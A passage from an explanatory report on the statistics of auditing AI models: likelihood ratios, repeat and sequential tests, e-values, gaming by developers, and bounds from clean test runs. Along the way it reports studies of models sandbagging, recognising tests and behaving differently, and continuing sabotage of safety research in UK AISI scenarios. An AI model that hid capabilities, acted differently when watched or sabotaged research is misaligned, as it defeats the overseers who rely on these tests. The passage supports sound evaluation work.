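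A gap can also have causes unrelated to the model recognising a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user phrased the input as a question. The auditor should therefore also run the comparison on models without a defeat device, to learn how large a gap ordinary changes of wording produce. The scoring must be the same in both settings, or a difference between graders could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour.

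The hardest part may be finding a fair sample of ordinary use. Some tasks, such as a designed attack scenario, exist only as tests. Where a comparison is possible, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors use the gap between behavior in tests and in ordinary use to limit what they conclude from the evaluation. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the permitted rate is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, well over the limit, even though the model seemed to comply. If nobody can estimate the gap, the auditor should report only how the model behaved under test conditions.

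### How the measured rates compare with what a sanction needs

The next table converts the measured rates into likelihood ratios and applies the example's invented base rate of 5%. For the partial swaps, it uses the 10% limit on false alarms as the false-alarm rate. The observed false-alarm rates were lower, so the true ratios may be considerably higher, but those rates come from only 26 genuine interfaces in two model families.

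| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of a violation after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-fit, trigger phrase | 97% | 10% | 9.7 | 34% |
| Person-fit, weakest type of harm | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |
| Person-fit, every request | 35% | 10% | 3.5 | 16% |
| Partial swap, easiest case | 100% | 10% | 10 | 34% |
| Partial swap, hardest case | 33% | 10% | 3.3 | 15% |
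| Audit game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 | 4% |

None of these flags would justify a finding of violation, even on the balance of probabilities, which requires a likelihood ratio above 19 at this base rate. With the invented costs for the three actions, all the person-fit and partial-swap flags would justify a re-test, the three strongest would also justify a one-month hold, and none would justify a fine. The blue team accused honest models slightly more often than sandbaggers. Taken at face value, an accusation would therefore lower the odds of a violation, but five models are far too few to rely on that result.

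A regulator could require a more extreme score before flagging a model, but it is hard to show that honest models almost never reach that score. The next table assumes that the test still detects 80% of violators and uses the illustrative percentages for the two higher standards of proof. The last column gives the number of independent honest models the test would have to clear, with no false flags, before the upper bound on its false-positive rate was low enough.

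| Standard of proof | Required likelihood ratio | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Honest models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | 19 | 4.2% | 71 |
| Clear and convincing (75%) | 57 | 1.4% | 214 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (95%) | 361 | 0.22% | About 1,350 |

A test that produced no false positives on 171 models would therefore meet the balance of probabilities, but not the two higher standards, provided that the models were independent and similar to the one being audited. The highest standard would require 1,350 independent models, which frontier developers have not released and are unlikely to release soon. To meet it with one automated test, a regulator would have to estimate the false-positive rate from a curve fitted to far fewer models, as WADA did with its growth hormone limits. The regulator would do better to treat a flag as a reason to look for other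 kinds of evidence, such as training records, internal messages or a direct demonstration of the forbidden behaviour.

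## Using repeat tests without being misled by them

A single flag from current tests is too weak to justify a finding of violation, but an auditor can usually test the model again. In the invented example, each independent flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 8. One flag raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 30%, a second raises it to 77%, and a third to 96%. With the illustrative percentages for each standard of proof, two flags would be enough for clear and convincing evidence, and three for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

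These gains assume that the later tests don't repeat the mistakes of the first, and that nobody can choose which results count.

### A loose screen before a strict finding

Suppose the regulator tests all 200 developers three times and the errors in the three tests are independent. The table compares three rules for deciding which developers to accuse based on the results.

| Rule | Compliant developers accused (of 190) | Violators accused (of 10) | Share of accusations that are right |
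|---|---|---|---|
| One test, one flag | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| At least two flags in three tests | 5.3 | 9.0 | 63% |
| Three flags in three tests | 0.2 | 5.1 | 96% |

Requiring three flags cuts the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.1%, but it also cuts the detection rate from 80% to 51%, because a violator that passes even one test escapes. Requiring only two of the three gives a false-positive rate of 2.8% and a detection rate of 90%, both better than a single test. However, the 63% in that row is an average over developers with three flags, who are 96% likely to be in violation, and developers with exactly two, who are only 43% likely to be. Under a balance-of-probabilities standard, the regulator should accuse only the developers with three flags and keep testing those with two.

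The three-flag rule also needs far fewer than 600 tests. Since one pass is enough to clear a developer, the regulator runs 200 first tests, 27 second tests and about eight third tests, or 235 in total.

A flag in the first round leads only to more testing, so the regulator can set a low screening threshold and accept many false flags. With the bell curves from the first section, it could flag 20% of compliant developers and 90% of violators, 47 developers in all. It could then run four new tests on each, average their scores, and set a sanction threshold that only 1% of compliant developers would cross. Over both stages, it would falsely accuse 0.2% of compliant developers and detect 88% of violators. A single test with the same false-positive rate would detect only 23% of violators.

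The cost rule also supports this design, because a re-test does little harm to a compliant developer. Requiring strong evidence to flag a developer at the first stage would defeat the purpose, since the second stage cannot catch a violator that the first has cleared.

### When the same error comes back

Suppose that 3 percentage points of the 10% false-positive rate come from a lasting trait of the model. For example, an honest model may have an unusual style that the scoring program mistakes for forbidden content. The test then flags 3% of compliant developers every time, and flags the rest by chance about 7% of the time. If s is the share with the lasting trait and r is the rate of chance flags among the others, the probability that a compliant developer gets k flags in a row is

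s + (1 − s) × rᵏ

Extra tests shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The table assumes that violators still pass or fail each test independently.

| Flags required in a row | Compliant developers accused (of 190) | Violators accused (of 10) | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 49% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 47% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 37% |
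| 10 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 16% |

The three-flag rule still falsely accuses about 3% of compliant developers, and only 47% of its accusations are correct, compared with 96% when the errors were independent. Each flag required beyond the second makes accusations less reliable, because compliant developers with the trait fail every test, while some violators pass each added test by chance.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020), a paper on software that helps groups reason about evidence, gives a similar invented example from sport. A swimmer belongs to a group in which 1% of athletes dope. The test has a false-positive rate of 2% and misses 5% of dopers. If her A sample is positive, the probability that she doped rises to 32%, and a positive B sample raises it to 96%. Her doctor then confirms that she took a permitted medicine that can cause a positive result. The medicine could explain both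 positives, so the probability falls to 49%.

Before relying on re-tests, a regulator can check whether the test keeps flagging the same honest models. If it calibrates the test on 171 honest models, as in the person-fit study of sandbagging, and the test flags 10% of them, it can test those 17 or so models twice more. Probably none of them will be flagged both times if the errors are independent, but about five will be if 3% of honest models have a lasting trait that triggers the test.

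### Re-tests that bring new information

How much a re-test adds depends on what the auditor changes.

| What the auditor changes | Errors it can expose | Errors that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance variation in the model's answers | Flaws in the questions, the scoring or the method |
| The questions | Unrepresentative or memorised questions | Flaws in the scoring or the method |
| The method | Flaws specific to the first method | Wrong assumptions behind both methods |
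| The laboratory | One team's mistakes in setup or judgement | Flaws in a method that both laboratories use |
| The level of access | Misreadings of behaviour that internal evidence can explain | Gaps in what the developer provides |

Repeating the same questions usually adds the least information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a 2.8% rate of disagreement between runs under one scoring method. At that rate, a second run would reproduce most of the errors in the first.

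Asking more questions of the same kind may not help either. Of the 11 models given a plain instruction to be cautious about everything, the person-fit test flagged 1 with 100 harmful requests and just 2 with 196. Only a different method, the comparison with an earlier estimate, exposed the rest.

Fuller access can also fail to correct a mistaken verdict if the auditor keeps a wrong assumption. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blue team accused Yew, an honest model, and was just as confident after being allowed to train the models, because it still misjudged Yew's size. A separate team that had not seen the first verdict might have questioned that assumption.

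When a second laboratory gets the same result using the same questions and scoring program, the regulator should not count this as a second independent flag. It could give the repeat a likelihood ratio well below 8, based on how often honest models with one flag get another. In the example with the lasting trait, a compliant developer with one flag has a 35% chance of getting a second, and a violator has an 80% chance, so the second flag has a ratio of only about 2.3.

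### Accept, reject or continue

Instead of fixing the number of tests in advance, the regulator can decide after each result whether it needs another. The statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for doing this in 1945. The auditor starts with a likelihood ratio of 1, multiplies it by the ratio for each new result, and compares it with two limits. If α is the acceptable false-positive rate and β is the acceptable rate of missed violations, then the auditor should

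- find a violation if the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α
- find compliance if it falls to β ÷ (1 − α)
- continue testing if it is between the two.

For an α of 1% and a β of 5%, the limits are 95 and about 0.05. In the running example, a flag multiplies the ratio by 8 and a pass multiplies it by about 0.22. Three flags in a row raise the ratio to 512, so the auditor finds a violation. Two passes in a row lower it to just below 0.05, so the auditor clears the developer. One flag and one pass leave it at 1.8, so the auditor runs another test.

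If the errors are independent, Wald's rule has a false-positive rate of about 0.4% and a detection rate of about 96%. Both rates are better than planned because the ratio moves in large steps and usually overshoots the limits. The rule takes an average of 2.7 tests for a compliant developer and 3.9 for a violator. The two-flags-in-three rule takes a similar number of tests but has a false-positive rate of 2.8% and a detection rate of 90%. Wald's rule does better because its extra tests go to the unclear cases.

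Auditors can also apply Wald's rule to single requests. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a model that gives forbidden answers 1% of the time from one that gives them 2% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. A test of fixed size needs about 850 to 900 requests. Wald's rule needs about 450 on average for the model at 1% and 550 for the one at 2%.

### Why repeated looks mislead

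An auditor cannot get the same saving by repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5% gives a false-positive rate of 5% only if the auditor checks once, at a time fixed in advance.

The p-value rises and falls by chance as data accumulate, so each additional test makes it more likely that at least one result will fall below 5%. An auditor who stops at the first such result may report a false positive that more data would have reversed. For normally distributed measurements, five equally spaced tests raise the false-positive rate to about 14%, ten to 19% and a hundred to 37%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps testing forever is certain to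 reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

This problem can arise without dishonesty. A team might test a model, find the result suspicious but inconclusive, and run 200 more prompts. If the result had been reassuring, the team would have stopped. To calculate a correct p-value, the team would have to know what it would have done after every possible result.

### Evidence as winnings from fair bets

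An anytime-valid test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the stated limit, however often the auditor checks the data and whenever the auditor stops. Most such tests rely on e-values, which an auditor can think of as winnings from bets against the claim that the developer complied.

In the running example, suppose the auditor starts with $1 and stakes all its money on each test. For every dollar staked, it gets back $8 after a flag and about 22 cents after a pass. If the developer complied, flags occur 10% of the time, so the average return is

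10% × $8 + 90% × $0.22 = $1

The bet is fair, and the auditor can't expect to profit from a series of fair bets by choosing when to quit. The chance that its $1 ever grows to $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, an auditor that always quit at $20 would profit on average. So if the auditor finds a violation only when it holds at least $20, its false-positive rate is at most 5%, even if it checks after every test. For a maximum rate of α, the required amount is 1 ÷ α dollars, a result known as Ville's inequality.

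Formally, an e-value is a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A running total that is an e-value at every possible stopping point is an e-process. The payouts in the example are the likelihood ratios of the two results, so the auditor's money is the same as the combined ratio in Wald's test. But the auditor can also change its bets as it learns, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the result. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, write the update as

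new amount = old amount × (1 + λ × Z)

Z measures how far the latest result deviates from intended behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1, and averages zero if the system works as intended. The auditor chooses λ, which sets the direction and size of the bet.

The auditor needs more evidence if it wants this freedom. In the earlier audit of 300 requests with a 1% cap, seven forbidden answers were enough to prove a violation. Suppose the auditor instead bets that the rate is 2%, so that each forbidden answer doubles its money and each acceptable one reduces it by about 1%. After 300 requests, seven forbidden answers would leave it with $6.50, and it would need nine to have at least $20. The ordinary test is better if the auditor is sure it will look only once.

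The money here is a likelihood ratio, so if the base rate of violations is 5%, having $20 makes a violation 51% likely, not 95%. That is barely above the balance of probabilities. Reaching 95% would take $361.

Betting also doesn't protect against a biased test. E-values control the error that comes from looking repeatedly, but not errors that recur at every look. If the test flags a particular compliant developer every time because of its model's style, the bet on that developer is not fair, and the auditor's money will keep growing.

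### Results from sequential audits of AI systems

Zhou and colleagues designed an audit for finding types of input that an AI system handles badly. The auditor chooses what to test next based on earlier answers and keeps two running totals. One measures evidence that the system falls below a required accuracy on some group that makes up at least 5% of all inputs. The other measures evidence that the auditor's search will not find such a group. The audit stops when either total reaches 20.

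The second total cannot start growing until the auditor has run a set number of tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that before this point, no anytime-valid test can correctly confirm a pass at a higher rate than it would wrongly confirm one. A regulator can therefore stop early to declare a violation, but can confirm a pass only after that number of tests.

Simulations tested the method on difficult science questions, using a system with a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. Automated auditors that had to learn where to look needed more answers, but did much better than those that followed a fixed sampling plan. In simulations of a system with no weakness, none of the methods detected one.

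Another audit tested a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An audit of average performance would pass it if the required accuracy were 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness. Each pass was statistically valid, because it showed only that that auditor's search was not finding the problem. A regulator that wants to certify a system needs evidence that the auditor's search would have found a weakness if there was one. One way to get this evidence is to plant weaknesses in other systems and count how many the search finds.

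*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests a rule based on Wald's by auditing small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The audits allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. The auditor saw only the predictions and could make up to 4,000 queries, or fewer if the pool of people was smaller. The table gives results for two models, each measured in two ways, with 20 runs per row. "High earners" means the auditor compared only men and women who actually earned more than $50,000.

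| Data and people compared | True gap | Average queries | Right verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dataset, everyone | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California census survey, everyone | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California census survey, high earners | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult dataset, high earners | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

In the easiest case, the auditor needed 191 queries instead of 4,000. This comparison overstates the benefit of stopping early, because a fixed test designed for such a large gap would also have needed far fewer than 4,000. When the gap was close to the limit, most audits ended without a verdict, although using all the available data gave the right answer every time for that model. A regulator needs to decide beforehand what happens after an inconclusive audit, which again depends on who has the burden of proof.

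Fuller access helped in some cases. On the California data, an auditor that could see the internal scores the model turns into predictions needed 708 queries instead of 2,349 to detect the 9.2-point gap. But it had no consistent advantage when comparing high earners, and sometimes did worse. It also measured a gap in scores, which is not quite what the rule limits.

The four rows contain no wrong verdicts, but in another case the auditor falsely accused a compliant model in 2 of 20 runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that Wald's thresholds do not guarantee the planned error rates in their more complicated test. A regulator planning to impose sanctions would do better to use a method with a proven limit on the false-positive rate, such as an e-process, or to measure that rate in much larger simulations.

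### Corrections for many different tests

A regulator will probably check each model for several kinds of violation. If it runs 20 independent tests with a false-positive rate of 5% each, a fully compliant developer has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate to at most 5%, the auditor allows each of the 20 tests a rate of 0.25%. An auditor using bets would need to reach $400 on one of the tests instead of $20. The correction works even if the tests' errors are related, but it makes violations harder to detect. With the example's bell curves, keeping the overall false-positive rate to at most 10% across 20 tests would cut each test's detection rate from 80% to 33%.

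Bharti and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining evidence. An auditor can average its winnings across all the tests or multiply them together. Multiplying works well if a system fails many tests slightly, because small gains compound, but if the system fails only one test, losses on the others can outweigh the gain. They therefore propose putting half the initial money on the average and half on the product.

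The researchers simulated 250 streams of data and set the tests' false-positive rate at 1%. When about three-quarters of the streams deviated, the product and the half-and-half test usually raised an alarm within about 50 rounds, sooner than the others. When very few deviated, the product had raised no alarm after 1,000 rounds, while the half-and-half test was about as fast as the Bonferroni correction. The results were similar for a medical imaging model tested on ten groups of images. The half-and-half test was close to the fastest both when the model was biased on eight of the groups and after the researchers had corrected the bias on all but one.

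These combined tests suit screening better than sanctions. An alarm means the system deviates somewhere, but a finding of violation has to name the requirement the developer broke. Multiplying also assumes that the errors in different streams are independent, whereas averaging remains valid when they are not.

### Repeats that favour the developer

Repeat tests can also produce a false pass. A violator in the running example has a 20% chance of passing one test. If it can try five times and submit the best result, its chance of at least one pass is

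1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

With ten tries, the chance is 89%. A compliant developer passes 90% of the time on its first try, so it benefits much less from extra tries.

If all developers can do this, nearly seven of the ten violators will have a pass, compared with two after a single test. The chance that a developer with a pass is in violation rises from 1.2% to 3.4%, but a regulator that doesn't know about the failed attempts will still calculate 1.2%. A developer can also vary the filters, the instructions or the version of the model between attempts and submit whichever combination passes.

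*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) examines when it is worthwhile for a company to submit a product it knows is bad. Its first example is a drug trial that costs $10 million and gives an ineffective drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to gain $5 million and pay $10 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects a profit of $40 million. If companies then submit 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial detects 80% of the effective ones, about 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

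Bad applicants therefore stay away only if

chance of approving a bad product ≤ cost of trying ÷ gain from approval

A regulator that knows the share of bad products can sometimes do well with a looser limit. Bates and colleagues prove that when the regulator doesn't know this share, only rules that satisfy this condition give the best worst-case result. With a looser rule, an unlimited supply of bad products could make approvals do more harm than good.

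They applied the condition to three simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming the trials cost $50 million. The table shows how much a company would expect to make by submitting a placebo.

| Approval requires | Chance for a placebo | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
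| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though Bates and colleagues note that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. Requiring success in both trials makes testing a placebo very unprofitable at ordinary drug values, while accepting success in either one almost doubles the placebo's chance of approval compared with a single trial.

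This is also an objection to setting thresholds from the costs of errors alone. Bates and colleagues worry about proposals such as the one by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, which would allow false-positive rates above 20% for the deadliest diseases. The calculations behind them treat the share of useless drugs as fixed, but a looser threshold would attract more useless drugs.

Suppose an attempt at an AI audit costs $1 million and clearance is worth $100 million. A violator's chance of passing must be at most 1% for an attempt to bring no expected profit, far below the 20% in the running example. At 20%, a violator expects a net gain of $19 million from a single attempt, or about $64 million if it can try up to five times and stop when it passes.

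The argument assumes that companies know whether their products are bad and can choose not to apply. A frontier developer may not know whether its model breaks a rule. If the law requires an audit of every model, a violator can't avoid it, although it can still decide whether to fix the problem beforehand. The condition therefore fits voluntary certification and release permits better than inspections of models already in use.

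### Letting the developer choose when to stop

In practice, a company also has some control over the amount of evidence. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models a regulator that announces its test and a company that then decides whether to apply. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also lets the company choose the size of its trial. Bates and colleagues observe that a company with a placebo would prefer small trials, which cost less and give more variable results. A regulator should therefore set a minimum size for each test.

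In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) let the company stop testing whenever it likes. They prove that, if the company receives its whole reward at the end, a bad product is unprofitable under every stopping strategy only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. This means the reward must behave like the winnings from fair or unfavourable bets on the product being good.

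They also show how to grant rewards in stages. The regulator sets several levels of evidence and a reward for reaching each one. A bad product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a level of 20, so the expected value of that level's reward to an applicant with a bad product is at most one-twentieth of its full value. The regulator sets the rewards so that these expected values add up to no more than the entry cost.

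In an invented AI example, an audit costs the developer $1 million. At an evidence level of 20, the developer may release the model to a few customers, which is worth $10 million. At a level of 200, it may release the model to everyone, which is worth another $100 million. A violating developer expects at most $0.5 million from each stage, so it can't profit on average, however long it keeps testing. This assumes that the developer pays the $1 million only once and that the regulator counts every result.

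### Counting every attempt

The regulator can require developers to register each attempt at a test before it starts, including the exact version of the model, the test and the planned analysis. A developer could then still repeat a test, but could not hide that it had done so.

The regulator should also require developers to report all results. Suppose a developer gets four flags and then a pass. If it reports only the pass, the probability of a violation appears to fall from 5% to 1.2%. If it reports all five results and their errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is about 910 and the probability rises to 98%. Honest developers need some protection, because early versions of a model often fail tests that the finished version passes. The regulator should combine results only from the same version, and treat failures by earlier versions as a reason to ask what the developer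 changed.

Registration works best when the auditor keeps the questions secret and runs the test itself, because it can then count the attempts. A developer can practise on a public benchmark as often as it likes without telling anyone, so the regulator may need access to the developer's computing logs or may have to treat a pass as weak evidence.

In unannounced tests, the auditor, not the developer, chooses the time and the model version. The auditor could query the public service through ordinary customer accounts, which would also make it harder for the model to recognise a test. Unannounced tests do not help if the developer can identify the auditor's accounts, so the regulator would have to change them regularly. For models used only inside the company, the auditor would need standing access.

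### What re-tests still cost

Some re-tests cost very little. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen using the model's previous answers, could estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The short test only estimates the full benchmark's result, so it can't correct the benchmark's flaws. Choosing questions this way also helps less as tests get longer. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

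Other tests are much more expensive. Some require a model to work on a task for hours, or an expert to grade each answer. Zhou and colleagues report that developers often use only 10 to 50 cases for this reason. The re-tests most likely to expose a lasting error are those that use another method or fuller access, and these may need new staff, secure premises and the developer's cooperation.

Delay can cost more than testing. In the invented figures, a re-test costs $1 million and a one-month hold costs $20 million, or roughly $5 million a week. If each re-test takes a week and the release has to wait, running three in sequence costs $15 million in delay. Running them at the same time cuts the cost of delay to $5 million, but the regulator may pay for tests it didn't need. Sequential testing is therefore most attractive when each test is quick or the model is already in use.

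Each test also exposes its questions, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can usually read the auditor's prompts and may train a later version on them. If the auditor has 3,000 secret questions and uses 300 new ones each time, it can run ten tests before it has to write more. Choosing the most informative questions for short tests makes the problem worse, because the auditor will use the best ones most often. A regulator should probably reserve some questions for re-tests that could lead to a sanction, and use a separate set for routine screening.

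## Judging how much a clean result proves

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. Suppose an auditor sends a model that many independent prompts and gets no harmful output. The exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the model's harm rate (the share of such prompts that produce a harmful output). Whether that bound is low enough depends on how rare the harm needs to be.

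The opposite calculation starts from the true harm rate and gives the chance that a model still has a clean run. Kaur calls this chance the probability of false certification.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | Almost 0% |
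| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of 0.01% would still pass it four times out of five.

### How many clean prompts a decision needs

In the same preprint, from July 2026, Kaur works out how long a clean run must be to justify releasing a model. The calculation compares an unacceptable harm rate, p, with an acceptable rate of half that. After n clean prompts,

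likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.07 if p is 1% and 0.77 if p is 0.1%. If the base rate is 5%, as in the invented example, a ratio of 0.07 would lower the chance of a violation to about 0.4%, and a ratio of 0.77 would lower it only to 3.9%.

Under the cost rule, with L as the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a delay, the ratio must be at most

1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

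With an L of 100, as before, the limit is 0.01 from even odds and 0.19 from the example's base rate.

| Harm rates compared | Clean prompts needed from even odds | Clean prompts needed from a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 915 | 330 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 9,204 | 3,319 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 92,097 | 33,213 |

Kaur's figures, in the middle column, follow correctly from the formula. They depend much more on how rare the harm is than on its cost. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of prompts needed, while a harm rate 100 times lower requires about 100 times as many.

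Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and its central bound dates from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and doesn't claim it is new. The inputs are weaker than the formula, which anyone can check. This is especially true of the harm rates, which Kaur had to assume because developers have published few estimates.

A model with half the rate, 0.05%, is acceptable, but it would produce four or five harmful outputs in 9,204 prompts on average. It would have a clean run only 1% of the time, so a regulator that insisted on one would reject 99% of such models. The regulator would do better to run a longer test and tolerate some failures. In 30,000 prompts, the same model would produce about 15 harmful outputs, and a result of exactly 15 has a likelihood ratio of 0.01, the same as the clean run. Kaur's figures therefore suit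 a developer whose model almost never produces the harmful output. If the acceptable rate were zero, about half of the 9,204 prompts would be enough.

### Related prompts

All these figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Statisticians estimate how much information this loses with

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a published bound.

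The loss of effective sample size can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, and questions that share a rule have an average correlation of 0.9. Its effective sample size is therefore only about 130, roughly a fortieth of the number of questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured what happens when evaluators ignore the correlation in a set of maths problems. The usual confidence intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but only 54% of the time when they came from ten.

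An auditor can't use one effective sample size for every purpose. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating the median but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured on average scores may therefore be wrong for rare harmful outputs, and a clean run contains no harmful outputs from which to estimate the correlation. The auditor could use a figure from an earlier model, or make the most cautious assumption and count each template, rather than each prompt, as one observation.

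### Prompts unlike real use

Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries to see how closely test prompts resemble real use. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

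Developers can bring tests closer to ordinary use by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this and had a newer OpenAI model write the next answer. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but the worst one for GPT-5.4, which concerned using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 21 times too low. If a clean simulation gave an upper bound of 0.01%, an error that large would mean the true bound was about 0.2%.

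The researchers work for OpenAI and tested its own models, but outsiders can use a version of the method. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with a public collection of older conversations, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data. Neither version is much use for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. It would be absent about 90% of the time.

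Many tests also collect only one answer to each prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An automated judge scored the answers, and wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10,000 could by itself produce a figure of 63%. But the judge flagged answers to only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its errors probably don't explain most of the increase.

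Small changes of wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19%. A model's settings can also change the result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports no harmful answers to one prompt at a low level of randomness and four at a higher level.

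### Tests with no measured detection rate

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research at an AI company. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found no sabotage, though they had not measured how often their method would detect it. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The researchers found it hard to tune the grader without any confirmed sabotage. They also acknowledged that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping notice.

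UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later version of the test with 297 scenarios. Again, none of the four Anthropic models tested spontaneously sabotaged the research. If the scenarios were independent and representative, the upper bound on each model's sabotage rate would be about 1%. But they are variations on a limited number of research goals and methods, so the true bound is probably higher.

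A second test did find differences between the four models. Each model took over a research task in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. This evidence is less direct, because models may rarely inherit such work in practice, and UK AISI doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. Opus 4.7's clean result is also hard to interpret, because Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who ran both tests, found that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the other models to show unprompted awareness that it was in a test.

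Auditors who plan to measure a detection rate on a positive control, a model they know has the behaviour, first need to check that the control works. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a model qualified only if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The researchers also had to be confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model.

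Even with a working control, a few trials leave the detection rate very uncertain. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, cites an earlier experiment in which three of four teams found an objective that researchers had trained into a model. The 95% interval for that detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. If such teams also accused 10% of safe models, an invented figure, the likelihood ratio of a clean report could range from 0.9, which is almost no evidence of safety, to 0.007, which is very strong evidence.

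### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

For any test, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

(1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

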